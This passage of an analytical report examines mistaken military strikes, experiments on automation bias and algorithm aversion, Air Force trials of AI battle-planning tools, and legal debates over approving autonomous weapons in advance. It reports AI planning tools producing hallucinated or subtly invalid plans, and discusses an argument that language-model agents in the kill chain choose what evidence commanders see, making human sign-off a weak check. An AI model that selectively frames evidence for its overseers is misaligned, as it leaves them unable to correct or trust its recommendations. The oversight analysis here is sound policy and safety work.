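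| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | Crew lacked the wider air picture | Classification criteria too broad; Tornado's IFF failed without a warning | Crews trained to fire early and trust the system; IFF codes not loaded |
| Patriot and F/A-18, 2003 | False track of a ballistic missile | Software misclassified a jet | Order to ready launchers given with automatic mode on |
| Rangers, 2009 | Intercepts, snipers and gunners all pointed to the wrong place | No fault reported | No contradictory view reached the platoon leader |
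| Kabul, 2021 | Crews followed the wrong white Corolla for eight hours | Missile hit the intended car | Weak sharing of information; no red team |
| Minab, 2026 | Database listed a school as a military site | No weapon fault reported; staff expected Maven to flag stale data | Analysts' notes never reached the main database; no civilian-harm review |

In the missile cases, the public evidence suggests that the missiles hit what they were aimed at, but the target was wrong. A commander who had asked only about accuracy would have been reassured and made the same mistake. The faults in the performance column are mostly in equipment that identifies targets, and in 1988 and 2003 following procedure correctly could have compensated for at least some of them.

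More time would have helped in some cases but not in others. The Patriot crew needed perhaps another minute, and staff at CENTCOM may have needed an hour with a recent photograph. In Kabul the crews had most of a day but lacked a reason to doubt their first judgement. Slowing the process may therefore achieve little unless someone uses the time to look for evidence that the target is the wrong one.

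The cases cannot show how often such mistakes happen, because investigators study only attacks that went wrong. Suppose two units each strike one house by mistake, one in 50 strikes and the other in 5,000. The inquiries might read almost identically, although the error rates are 2% and 0.02%. Investigators can also exaggerate the importance of whatever they find. Petty officers on many other ships may have shouted altitudes without checking them, but nobody investigated when the aircraft turned away.

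Even a count of all attacks would not be enough. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 2003 campaign, and Patriots shot down two aircraft, or roughly one per 20,000 sorties. That is not Patriot's error rate, because many of those flights never came near a battery and crews may have caught other misidentifications before firing. The Defense Science Board noted that the roughly 60 deployed Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare failure was likely to kill someone. A commander told that a fault is rare should ask how many chances it will have to occur.

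### Whether the lessons reach commanders

An inquiry helps the next commander only if somebody turns its findings into training, procedures or a correction to a database. After the Kabul strike and others that killed civilians, the Pentagon adopted the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan in 2022 to do this. The plan created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence as a hub for analysis and training, which federal law requires the Pentagon to run. Staff in the wider programme also mapped civilian surroundings for commanders and developed ways to carry out strikes that were less dangerous to civilians.

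According to Military Times, the programme had lost staff, its active steering committee and the funding for its data platform by the time the Pentagon's inspector general reviewed it in May 2026. The review assessed the whole programme and did not investigate Minab, so it is not evidence that a larger staff would have caught the error there. But checking what now stands at an old military address is close to those teams' main task.

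The loss of the data platform may do the most lasting damage. A commander in one region can learn from a mistake in another only if both regions' mistakes are recorded in a comparable form. The Patriot record shows that it helps little for specialists to know about a fault if no one has the authority and money to act on it. With the steering committee idle, it is unclear who would decide whether intelligence staff, CENTCOM or Palantir should check targets for outdated data.

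The Pentagon is continuing some follow-up work. The targeting doctrine it approved in April has new content on reducing civilian harm, although The Straits Times could not establish whether the new content reflects lessons from the Iran war. In October, CENTCOM held a symposium on reducing civilian harm with technical experts and some foreign allies.

Congress may force the release of the Minab findings. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to send the committee its final report within 30 days of completion, and the Senate draft also seeks the release of this and other civilian-harm investigations. The House bill's 30 days would start only when the Pentagon declares the work complete. In October officials told Bloomberg that the investigation had been nearly finished for several months, but the department's official position was that it was still under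 way.

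## Experiments and surveys on how people judge machine recommendations

Experimenters can measure how often people accept bad advice from a machine, because they decide beforehand when the advice will be wrong. Inquiries into mistaken attacks cannot establish this rate. However, the participants in experiments are usually students or members of the public looking at pictures, and their decisions harm no one.

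### Two opposite mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other available information that should lead people to reject it. Acting on a wrong recommendation is an error of commission, which the Patriot crews made when they trusted a false label. Failing to act because the machine gave no warning is an error of omission. CENTCOM staff may have made this kind of error before the Minab strike, if they expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence.

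People make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, when they reject machine advice that is better than their own judgement. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the *Vincennes* as an example, arguing that Aegis correctly identified Flight 655 as an airliner and the crew rejected this. The official inquiry only partly supports that account, because the crew overlooked good data but did not overrule a recommendation. A clearer example would be a commander who dismissed a correct alert that a barracks had become a school.

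Researchers need to measure how often people accept wrong recommendations and how often they reject correct ones. An officer who rejected every recommendation would show no automation bias, but would also gain nothing from the software.

### How an experiment tells them apart

In the usual design, a participant first judges a picture alone, which shows what they would have decided without the machine. They then see a recommendation, which the experimenters have made right or wrong at random, and can keep or change their answer. A participant who abandons a right answer for wrong advice shows automation bias. Keeping a wrong answer despite right advice shows algorithm aversion, or perhaps just confidence in the original answer.

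Changing an answer is not always unreasonable, even when the advice turns out to be wrong. Suppose an analyst is right with probability p and a program with probability q, the question has only two possible answers, and the two make their mistakes independently. When they disagree, the chance that the program is right is

q(1 − p) / [q(1 − p) + p(1 − q)]

If an analyst is right 77% of the time and a program is right 90% of the time, the program has a 73% chance of being right when they disagree, so the analyst should usually accept its answer. If the program is right only half the time, that chance falls to 23%, and the analyst should usually keep their own answer. An analyst who doesn't know the program's error rate cannot tell which to do.

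Participants in the experiments described here were not given that figure either, so some of what researchers count as automation bias may be reasonable trust in a system whose record the participants did not know.

### West Point cadets compared with the public

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, where the US Army trains future officers. The director of a compulsory international relations course emailed 529 cadets, offering a bonus worth 0.1% of the course's points, and about 45% completed the survey. Two of the three researchers have ties to the institutions concerned. Michael Horowitz led the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09, and Laura Resnick Samotin works at West Point.

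The comparison group came from an earlier experiment, reported in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), which gave the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. The new study used the 702 who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. They practised five times without a time limit and learned after each attempt whether they had been right. In the ten test rounds they had 7 or 10 seconds and could not see every feature clearly.

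After giving a first answer, participants usually received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. A sentence described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained for the task or still undergoing that testing and training. Combining the two kinds of adviser, the two descriptions, and correct or incorrect advice produced eight conditions. In a ninth, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

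To measure automation bias, the researchers used only the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a guide. When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets switched to it in 8.3% of cases (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%), compared with 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%). The researchers adjusted these figures for age, sex, practice scores, background in AI and trust in it. The raw counts were 20 switches by cadets and 143 by the public. Kahn and colleagues also report lower rates of 3.9% and 9.0%, calculated over all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right and this mistake was impossible.

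| Measure | Cadets | Public aged 25 or under |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Answers changed after any advice | 14% | 23% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, adjusted | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| AI knowledge score, from 0 to 1 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Trust in AI score, from 0 to 1 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

The practice scores make the groups harder to compare. A score of 52% is barely better than guessing between two answers, and someone who is guessing loses almost no accuracy by following advice that is right half the time. The gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds give only a crude measure of skill.

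The cadets also had more chances to give up a right answer. If both groups were as accurate in the test as during practice, the cadets gave up a right answer for wrong AI advice in about 10% of the rounds where they could have done so, and the public in about 35%. On that rough estimate, the groups' behaviour differed more than it appears to from the published percentages.

The results on algorithm aversion are less convincing. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the easier rounds with AI advice, and conclude that aversion was far more common than bias. For the cadets, this means 229 rejections, but only about 258 of those rounds can have contained correct advice. The cadets would have had to start with a wrong answer in nearly nine of every ten of these, although they were right 77% of the time in practice. The count seems to include cadets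 who kept a right answer that the AI had confirmed. If so, it is a poor measure of aversion in either group.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one described as still in testing. Whether the adviser was human or machine made no significant difference. In the young public sample, neither factor made a significant difference. It is encouraging that future officers treat testing as relevant, but the description was no guide to accuracy here, because the advice was right or wrong at random in both cases. A commander who hears at a briefing that a system is "extensively tested", but not its error rate, could have similarly little basis for judging its advice.

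### What military education may have changed

Kahn and colleagues suggest that training helped the cadets, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. West Point teaches all its cadets about working with AI, and the cadets knew more about AI than the public did. Of the 236 cadets, 33 answered both knowledge questions correctly, compared with 25 of the roughly 9,000 people in the earlier experiment.

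The cadets were more likely than the public to see benefits in AI, but also more likely to call it dangerous. Cadets who thought AI was less accurate than humans outnumbered those who thought it more accurate by 7 percentage points, while in the public sample those who thought it more accurate led by 27 points.

But neither background in AI nor trust in it predicted who would follow wrong advice once the researchers controlled for the other factors. Something else about West Point may explain the difference, such as whom it admits, how it teaches decision-making, or how seriously cadets take a test set by their own academy. The public sample was also less male, came from nine countries, and took the test in 2022, before chatbots had made many people familiar with AI's mistakes. The researchers argue that the time gap does not matter because the aircraft task has not changed. That may be true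 of people's skill at the task, but it is less certain of their willingness to take a machine's advice.

A stronger test of training would give the AI instruction to a randomly chosen group of cadets first, then test all the cadets before the others received it. These results show only that one group of future officers made fewer errors of commission on one task.

### The earlier nine-country experiment

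Horowitz and Kahn mainly measured how often people changed their answers, whether they corrected a mistake or abandoned a right answer. People changed 23% of their answers across all conditions with advice.

Horowitz and Kahn's main finding is that people's chance of changing their answer after AI advice rose and then fell with their background in AI, an index of their knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. The predicted chance was 20% at the bottom of the index, 25% with a moderate background and 16% at the top. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to beginners' overconfidence, arguing that people who know a little about AI think they understand it, while those who know more also recognise its limits.

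The falling part of the curve rests on less evidence than the size of the survey suggests, because three-quarters of the answers came from people who scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, so few people were near the top. A lower rate of switching also does not necessarily mean better judgement, since experts could be ignoring good advice. A smaller analysis measured accuracy among people who had done badly during practice. When the AI's advice led these people to switch between a right and a wrong answer, those with little background in AI ended up right about half the time, compared with nearly 70% of the time for those with the most background.

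If the same pattern holds for officers, a brief introduction to AI could increase their reliance on it before further training reduces that reliance. The West Point results don't rule this out, because the researchers tested for a straight-line effect of AI background and could have missed a rise followed by a fall.

People's confidence in their own skill also mattered. Those who got every practice round right changed 18% of their answers after AI advice, compared with more than 25% of those who got none right. People also deferred to a human analyst described as extensively tested, accepting the analyst's advice about 24% of the time however well they had done in practice.

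### Simulated decisions to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues found that participants deferred much more often. They told participants that they were directing an armed drone, and showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage done by a drone strike. In each of twelve rounds, participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried.

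A robot then agreed or disagreed, and the participant could change the identification before deciding whether to fire. The robot had told participants that it could process such images but could make mistakes. It actually could not process them, and it disagreed in half the rounds regardless of whether the participant was right. Participants could not discover this during the experiment because nobody told them whether their decisions were correct.

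In the first experiment, 135 students sat with a life-sized robot or a projection of one, and changed their identification 58.3% of the time when the robot disagreed with it. In the second experiment, 423 Americans took part online and changed theirs in 67.3% of disagreements. The robot disagreed in half of the rounds, and in those rounds accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% among the students and from 65.0% to 41.3% online, the latter being worse than guessing. Almost nobody changed their answer when the robot agreed, so the loss averaged over all rounds was about half as large.

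Participants trusted the robot because they thought it was good at the task. On a five-point scale, the online group rated its ability at 3.78 and their own at 2.85. By the formula above, someone who is 65% accurate and believes the robot is 80% accurate should expect it to be right in 68% of disagreements, so deferring to it would be reasonable. The participants' error was to believe the robot was good at the task. The experimenters had encouraged that belief and gave them no way to test it.

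A humanlike appearance made little difference. Online participants deferred to a talking humanoid in 67.9% of disagreements, and in 65.1% to a plain machine that displayed its advice in a text box. Like the students, they were less willing to change their classification of a target from ally to enemy on the robot's advice than from enemy to ally. Advice not to attack may therefore be more persuasive than advice to attack, at least when participants have just seen pictures of children.

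Holbrook and colleagues did not include a human adviser, so they could not separate trust in machines from deference to any partner who sounds competent. Their participants also had to rely on a fading memory they could not check, whereas the cadets in the easier rounds could compare the aircraft with a guide. This difference probably explains part of the gap in results. In targeting, an officer who can open the imagery behind a recommendation is closer to the cadets' position, while one who receives only a summary is closer to that of Holbrook's participants.

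### Air Force trials of machine-made plans

In 2025 the US Air Force tried out AI tools with serving personnel in a series of tests called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The tools produced courses of action, which are plans for using particular aircraft and weapons against a given set of targets. Such plans influence how an attack happens, but in these tests someone else had already chosen the targets.

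After the second trial, Major General Robert Claude said the tools had produced plans about 400 times faster than human staff, but that not all of the plans would work, according to Breaking Defense. Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can* reports that staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in about eight seconds. The software was therefore about 400 times faster per plan and about 120 times faster at delivering a set of options. Its errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. An officer in a hurry could easily miss such a mistake because the rest of the plan would look sound.

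The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the software in that trial was about as accurate as people. Two vendors each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. In one case 70% of the recommendations were valid, and the Air Force said that one adjustment to the algorithm would have raised this above 90%. Even at 90%, a list of 300 would contain about 30 invalid plans, and no staff could check all 300 by hand. The commander would depend on a ranking, so the quality of the top few plans matters more than the average quality.

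Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the series, said that in the third trial, in September 2025, the tools took less than a minute and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans passed, according to the U.S. Air Force. On these figures, the general's warning that some plans would not work applies more to human staff than to the best tool.

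Two details in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) suggest that the comparison favours the software. The 97% figure is for the best of several tools, and the scenario involved a combination of services that Air Force training does not usually cover, so planners might have done much better on a familiar problem. The figures also come from the programme's director, who has an interest in its success. The tests also produced hallucinations, which are plausible but false outputs, according to the headline of TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*.

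The trials are valuable because they used military professionals and complex problems. But their main figures measure the plans, not whether a commander would notice the faulty ones. At 97% validity, about one plan in 33 is faulty, and an officer who has just approved thirty good plans in a row may well check the next one less carefully.

### What officers and civilians say they would accept

According to Kahn and colleagues, some military respondents trusted AI in theory but were conservative about when to use it and how much oversight it needed. They cite research by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow on US cadets, and a later study of the US military by Lushenko. The later study was a conjoint experiment, in which respondents choose between invented options whose features vary.

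These answers are useful to anyone introducing such software, because officers who distrust it may refuse to use it. They are weaker evidence of how those officers would treat a particular recommendation on duty. The cadets and the young members of the public had nearly identical trust scores, yet the civilians followed wrong AI advice about twice as often.

The general public also distinguishes between military uses of AI. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about six such uses in January 2026. A defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention had the least support in every country, although its average fell below the midpoint of the seven-point scale only in Britain, at 3.89. Among the three lethal uses, respondents were most comfortable with AI that identifies possible targets for later air strikes.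 People who objected to machines making life-and-death decisions opposed the fully autonomous system more strongly, but they did not oppose military AI in general. Public opinion may therefore put little pressure on armed forces over targeting software, as long as a person formally approves each strike.

### How closely the studies resemble an approval

None of these studies put a commander with engagement authority in front of a real recommendation. The table shows what each one included.

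| Study | Command experience | Time pressure | Staff advice | Performance data | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | Cadets, not yet officers | 7 or 10 seconds per picture | One adviser | A sentence about testing | Small bonus for taking part |
| Horowitz and Kahn | General public | 7 or 10 seconds per picture | One adviser | A sentence about testing | None |
| Holbrook and colleagues | Students and online volunteers | Images flashed briefly, then no limit | One robot | A warning that the robot was fallible | Simulated deaths |
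| Air Force trials | Serving personnel who made plans | Timed problems | Human planning teams | Aircraft and weapons specified | An exercise |
| Jungherr and colleagues | General public | None | None | None | None |

In a real approval, a lawyer or an intelligence officer may catch an error that one person alone would miss. But several people may each assume that someone else has checked, as happened with the F-14 label on the *Vincennes*. Kahn and colleagues propose experiments with teams, and with sergeants and mid-career officers, who may behave differently from cadets.

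The experiments also gave participants wrong advice unrealistically often, about half the time, while the Israeli check of Lavender found one name in ten wrong. According to a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. More accurate software could therefore make people more likely to accept the wrong recommendations it still produces.

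A headquarters cannot judge a software upgrade from the error rate alone, because users may accept a larger share of the remaining errors. Suppose the software is wrong in one recommendation in ten and its users accept a fifth of those errors. They then approve two wrong targets in every hundred recommendations. If engineers halve the error rate but users come to accept half the errors, the number rises to 2.5. The acceptance rates in this example are invented.

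Some behaviour that looks like automation bias comes from orders. If commanders want more targets and allow 20 seconds for each name, as one officer reported from Gaza, staff who accept the software's answer may be doing what their superiors expect. Kahn and colleagues make a similar point about procedures that instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. In such cases, training individuals to be sceptical would achieve little unless the procedure also changed.

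The order of events also differs. In all three experiments on advice, participants committed to an answer before they saw the recommendation, and the cadets also saw a reminder of their answer. An analyst using Maven sees the software's label first and may never form an independent view, so the experiments may underestimate how much the analyst relies on the machine.

To reduce over-reliance on AI, Holbrook and colleagues propose making people deliberate before they receive its advice, or providing the advice only on request. They cite an experiment in which such measures worked, although its participants were planning healthy meals. Kahn and colleagues cite research that supports making people verify an output independently. According to that research, simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust.

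Independent checks take time, because an analyst who has to find the launchers in an image before the labels appear does much of the work the software was supposed to save. A headquarters would probably have to limit these checks to a sample of its targets, and could add a few recommendations it knew to be wrong. Within weeks it would have a record of how often its staff changed a right answer to a wrong one, measured on the imagery and software they use every day.

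## Arguments over whether approval in advance is enough

Experiments can show how often people accept a wrong recommendation, but they cannot determine how much a commander must judge personally. A commander who launches a munition that searches for targets sees no recommendation to accept or reject, because the munition selects the individual target after launch. Defenders and opponents of such launches often agree on these facts but disagree about what an approval is supposed to achieve.

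### Artillery, homing missiles and subordinates

Defenders of advance approval say that commanders have always approved force without seeing everything. An artillery commander fires at a map reference and may never see what the shells hit. A pilot fires a homing missile and turns away. A company commander sends out a patrol to ambush supply vehicles, and the patrol leader decides which vehicle to attack. On this view, a commander who gives a munition a target type, an area and a time limit makes the same kind of decision. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, notes that armed forces have used software to control weapons for more than forty years.

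The comparison has influenced the UN talks. Sari records that some delegations warned in 2026 that a broad definition of autonomous weapons could cover fire-and-forget and homing missiles, which forces can use lawfully. Anyone who rejects approval in advance altogether would have to explain why those missiles are acceptable.

One explanation is that less can change after launch. An artillery shell lands near a place the commander chose, usually within a minute or two. The American HARM missile homes in on radars, as the Harpy does, but a person directs it at a target and its flight is short. The Harpy can search for two and a half hours and travel more than 300 miles, according to a comparison that Sari cites.

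The patrol is a closer match, because its leader chooses the target after the commander has approved the mission. But the patrol leader has a legal duty to verify that target. When states drafted Additional Protocol I, Switzerland and Austria thought precautions like this could apply only to senior commanders. The British manual on the law of armed conflict, which Sari quotes, now extends responsibility to "single soldiers opening fire on their own initiative", if they have discretion over how to attack. A munition has no such duty, and it cannot question its orders or notice a driver waving a white flag unless engineers have designed it to. The commander has therefore delegated the choice of target to something that cannot take responsibility for it.

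### Approving a class of targets

Rocket launchers are military objectives as a class, but the vehicle under the munition may be a lorry. Sari argues that the duty to verify applies to the particular object, citing judgments of the Yugoslavia tribunal. Pavle Strugar, a Yugoslav general, was tried over the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town. The judges did not accept the possibility that enemy forces were somewhere inside the walls as a justification. They asked whether credible intelligence supported treating the specific target as military, and found none. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, the appeal judges refused to assess attacks by the character of the zone where they took place. By the same reasoning, the presence of launchers in a search area does not make every vehicle there a target.

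Sari divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the target falls into a legal category that forces may attack, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one already checked. Before launching a Harpy, the operator can complete only the legal categorisation, by deciding that hostile air-defence radars are military objectives, and the munition performs the other three tasks wholly or in part.

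Proportionality is harder still, because it depends on what surrounds the target. Suppose a launcher is equally likely to be in any of four places. Three are empty fields, and the fourth is beside a clinic, where an attack would probably kill twelve people. The average is three deaths per attack. Suppose also that the commander would accept three deaths to destroy the launcher but not twelve, though the law sets no such figures. Judged by the average, launching the munition looks acceptable, but there is a one-in-four chance that it will make an attack the commander would have refused.

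Sari goes further, arguing that the proportionality rule applies only once the actual target has been chosen, which here happens after launch. He cites the lawyer Daniele Amoroso, who thinks a calculation made at the planning stage is adequate only when forces program a weapon that does not loiter for a deliberate, planned mission. William Boothby, another specialist in weapons law, would apply the rule earlier, before the system has recognised a target.

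Defenders of advance approval can answer that the commander should redraw the search area. If it excluded the place beside the clinic, every remaining attack would be acceptable, and it would not matter which launcher the munition found. Commanders could therefore test a weapon's limits by asking whether they would approve every attack it could make within them. The answer may often be yes at sea, but it will seldom be yes in a town. The commander also has to consider whether the launcher will still be worth destroying at the end of the search. It might not be if, for instance, a ceasefire is due to begin by then.

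No weapon passes this test perfectly, because recognition software could mistake a lorry for a launcher anywhere. The commander has to accept some risk of error, as with a bomb whose guidance may fail. On Sari's reading, the commander might not have fully met the legal duty even when the weapon passes the test. But people in the area would face about the same danger as if the commander had approved each attack separately. That is a good reason to treat approval in advance as adequate in those cases.

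### Judgement spread over many people

Another defence is that the debate focuses too much on the final approval. The researcher Merel Ekelhof has argued that many people share the work of targeting, so asking whether one person at the end had control misses most of the judgement involved. In NATO's process for planned attacks, for example, analysts, reviewers of the intelligence file, lawyers and the commander all consider a target before anyone makes the final identification. Sari finds that each stage fulfils only part of the duty to verify. With an autonomous weapon, the engineers who choose the training images also contribute.

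A pilot who bombs coordinates from an approved list may know much less about the target than an analyst who has studied it for a month, but few people would say this makes the attack uncontrolled.

Extra reviewers help much less if they all rely on the same information. If five reviewers each independently caught half of all wrong targets, only about 3% of the errors would get past all five. But if they all read the same outdated file and nobody looked at a recent picture, every error in the file would get past them. Officials' accounts of the Minab strike describe a similar failure.

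Staff can follow the procedure without anyone answering the legal question. Sari cites Ekelhof's own observation that staff may sometimes complete a positive identification from a single intelligence source that does not show whether the object is a lawful target. Positive identification, the last stage, is also important because it compares the object itself with the file staff have relied on until then, which may be weeks old. If a weapon makes this comparison, people lose their last chance to notice a difference.

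People who share the work can still make sound decisions if a particular person is responsible for each task, such as checking the sources or accepting the weapon's error rate for the area. A commander need not do these tasks personally, but should be able to find out who did.

### When software interprets the commander's order

Software can take over much of the judgement even when a human approves every target. Davidovic (2026) argues this about agents built on large language models in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (the kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to attacking it). In such an agent, the model plans the steps towards a goal, uses other tools to carry them out, checks the results and tries again.

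In one of Davidovic's examples, a commander tells the system that a hostage may be in one of several trucks and asks it to work out which one. Older software could search only for things someone had programmed it to find. An agent might pick out a patch of blue in three camera images, match it to the hostage's clothing and report the most likely truck. If the images were poor, it could send a drone for a closer look.

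Davidovic argues that this transfers both initiative and interpretation to the system. It decides which sensors to use, when it has enough evidence and when to consult a person. It also decides how to interpret the commander's instructions and which of two conflicting reports to rely on. Its memory can affect these decisions. If tree shade altered the colour of an enemy vehicle last week, the system may accept a lower confidence level for a similar vehicle today. An observer who saw it treat two apparently identical vehicles differently could not easily tell whether it was using relevant information or had made a mistake.

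Davidovic holds that human judgement must at least help explain why forces struck one target and not another. She doubts that testing before deployment is enough, because an AI agent sets its own intermediate goals and changes them as the situation develops. She also does not think people could supervise the agent in real time, because the volume of data would require another AI system, which would also have to interpret the data.

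She uses an analogy to answer those who rely on the final human decision. A police officer tells a prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves an alibi. The prosecutor brings the charge, but mainly because of what the officer chose to include.

The analogy with a court that receives a selective police file fits a commander who sees only the agent's summary. It fits less well if staff can search the original reports and find what the agent omitted. Courts address selective files partly by requiring disclosure and letting a defence lawyer challenge the evidence, and a headquarters could adopt similar measures. Commanders have always depended on intelligence officers to choose what they see. But a commander can question an officer about what was left out, whereas an agent's explanation of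 its choices may not describe how it made them.

Davidovic acknowledges that it is unclear how far armed forces have adopted such agents. She knows of no public evidence that Lattice, a command system made by the defence company Anduril, has one at its core. But the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for developing agents for uses "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The Pentagon's innovation unit has also offered a $100 million prize for software that lets people direct autonomous vehicles in plain language.

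She considers a ban unrealistic and wants armed forces to stop treating human sign-off as a central safeguard. Her alternatives include new testing methods and fixed rules that the language model does not interpret. One such rule might block any recommendation based on a single source. She accepts that human control can reduce the risks from recognition software on one-way attack drones. If she is right, a commander who personally sets a loitering munition's target type and search area may exercise more judgement than one who approves an ordinary air strike on a target that an agent found.

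### Learning to judge an opaque system

In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) are more hopeful about what commanders can learn. They call a system opaque if people cannot see how it gets from its inputs to its outputs. In their view, soldiers can still use such a system responsibly if they have good practical judgement and at least a minimal understanding of what it does. They compare a skilled operator to an animal handler, who learns from small cues what an animal is about to do.

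Those who think advance approval is not enough also argue that people notice things no designer listed. A targeting system may correctly identify an enemy soldier who is bathing or sitting in the sun, but a person looking at the same image might hesitate to attack. Even if the law permits the attack, whether to make it is a separate question.

Wood and Rebera treat judgement as a limited resource that fatigue and overload deplete. They argue that a commander should consider deploying an opaque system only when she expects to run short of judgement for the decisions ahead, and when neither subordinates nor more predictable software can take on enough of the work. In their example, a commander can handle the enemy forces now gathering but could not cope if a second front opened. She might then let a system launch interceptors at incoming missiles on its own while she makes the other targeting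 decisions. They add that superiors should withhold opaque systems from officers who lack the judgement to use them, and that nobody should deploy one without understanding roughly what mistakes it might make.

Wood and Rebera agree with Davidovic that a human presence does not guarantee control, but they differ from her on how much experience can help. The comparison with an animal handler is most convincing when a system behaves consistently and its operator sees the results. Air-defence crews who practise with the same radar for months can learn where it loses tracks. A commander who approves strikes from a list may never find out which ones were wrong. Experience with an agent may also mislead after the agent is updated or its memory changes.

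The approach also requires commanders to estimate how much judgement they have left, which is hardest when they are exhausted. Wood and Rebera say that someone who has delegated only what was necessary should finish the day with almost none left. That would leave little for an unexpected attack in the evening, so a prudent commander would probably delegate sooner. Their case is philosophical, and they report no trial showing that training in practical judgement reduces mistakes. They present the approach as an addition to technical safeguards and institutional rules, which makes their claim modest and easier to accept.

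### Writing the decision down beforehand

Devitt proposes that commanders think through their decisions before deployment, because some autonomous systems act too fast for a human to follow and others do so little for so long that attention drifts. A commander would write an "advance control directive" with lawyers, engineers and operational experts. In simulation, they could slow down a fast engagement or speed up a month-long undersea patrol and examine each decision at a human pace. Under this approach, which Devitt calls "meaningful human command", someone remains responsible for the deployment without controlling it constantly.

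The military directive is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide. Devitt lists nine kinds of content for the military version. The table applies them to the loitering munition, using invented entries, and gives an example of what each might fail to cover.

| Content of the directive | Possible entry | What the entry might not cover |
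|---|---|---|
| Capability | Speed, endurance, sensors and known weaknesses | A software update after the last test |
| Operating conditions | Open country in dry weather | Smoke from a burning field |
| Authorised missions | Rocket launchers in one area for forty minutes | A crew that tries to surrender |
| Legal and governance rules | Rules of engagement and the no-strike list | A ceasefire announced while the link is down |
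| Commander's goals, values and risk preferences | Better to miss a launcher than hit a lorry | Rockets start to hit a friendly hospital |
| Lines of responsibility | Duties of the maker, the crew and the commander | A fault that nobody can trace to one of them |
| Safety procedures | Come down in the river if no target appears | People swimming there |
| Damaged munitions | A team to recover any that fail to explode | A crash behind enemy lines |
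| Records | Images and target matches from the flight | The impact destroys the log |

Writing a directive would force people to face questions they might otherwise leave to the software. Devitt asks whether an autonomous vessel on a secret mission should help a stranded boat if that would reveal its position. A commander who has not considered this has still made a decision, because the vessel will do whatever its program implies. Armed forces could also reuse and improve directives, making later ones quicker to write.

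Devitt acknowledges a wealth of evidence that advance care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, partly because a patient's condition can change in ways nobody discussed. Devitt hopes that forces can confine a machine to a narrower set of functions, and notes that it will not reconsider the agreement. But a doctor can recognise that a directive did not anticipate the present situation, whereas a munition may carry on as instructed. Patients also accept risks to themselves, while the people in a munition's search area have not agreed to any risk.

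An instruction to stop in unfamiliar conditions would help only if the software recognised those conditions. Devitt warns that recognising them may be intractable, and that a directive may not fully explain behaviour nobody expected. A directive is therefore most useful for a narrow task in a well-known setting. For a broad task, it could give a commander false confidence, because a long document looks thorough even when it omits the situation that arises.

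### What a commander must have known

If an autonomous weapon kills civilians, the commander's guilt depends partly on the charge. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to attack civilians intentionally, or to launch an attack knowing it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. An honest mistake about what the software would recognise would not normally meet that standard. The Yugoslavia tribunal also accepted recklessness in the Galić case. That could cover a commander who knew that a munition misidentified lorries as launchers and still sent it over a busy road.

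Command responsibility in the strict sense concerns crimes by subordinates. Under Article 86 of Additional Protocol I, superiors are responsible if they knew, or "had information which should have enabled them to conclude", that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a breach, and did not take all feasible measures to prevent or punish it. The Rome Statute is stricter and includes military commanders who should have known. In the Čelebići appeal of 2001, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that, under its own rules, a superior must have had information available that gave notice of the crimes, and that failing to look for such information was not enough.

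The rules on command responsibility are hard to apply to autonomous weapons because a munition cannot commit a crime. If a crew launches one in good faith and the software makes a mistake, there may be no crime by a subordinate for which the commander could be responsible. The rules are more likely to matter when people misuse the weapon, for instance when a crew keeps launching munitions into crowded areas without checking who is there.

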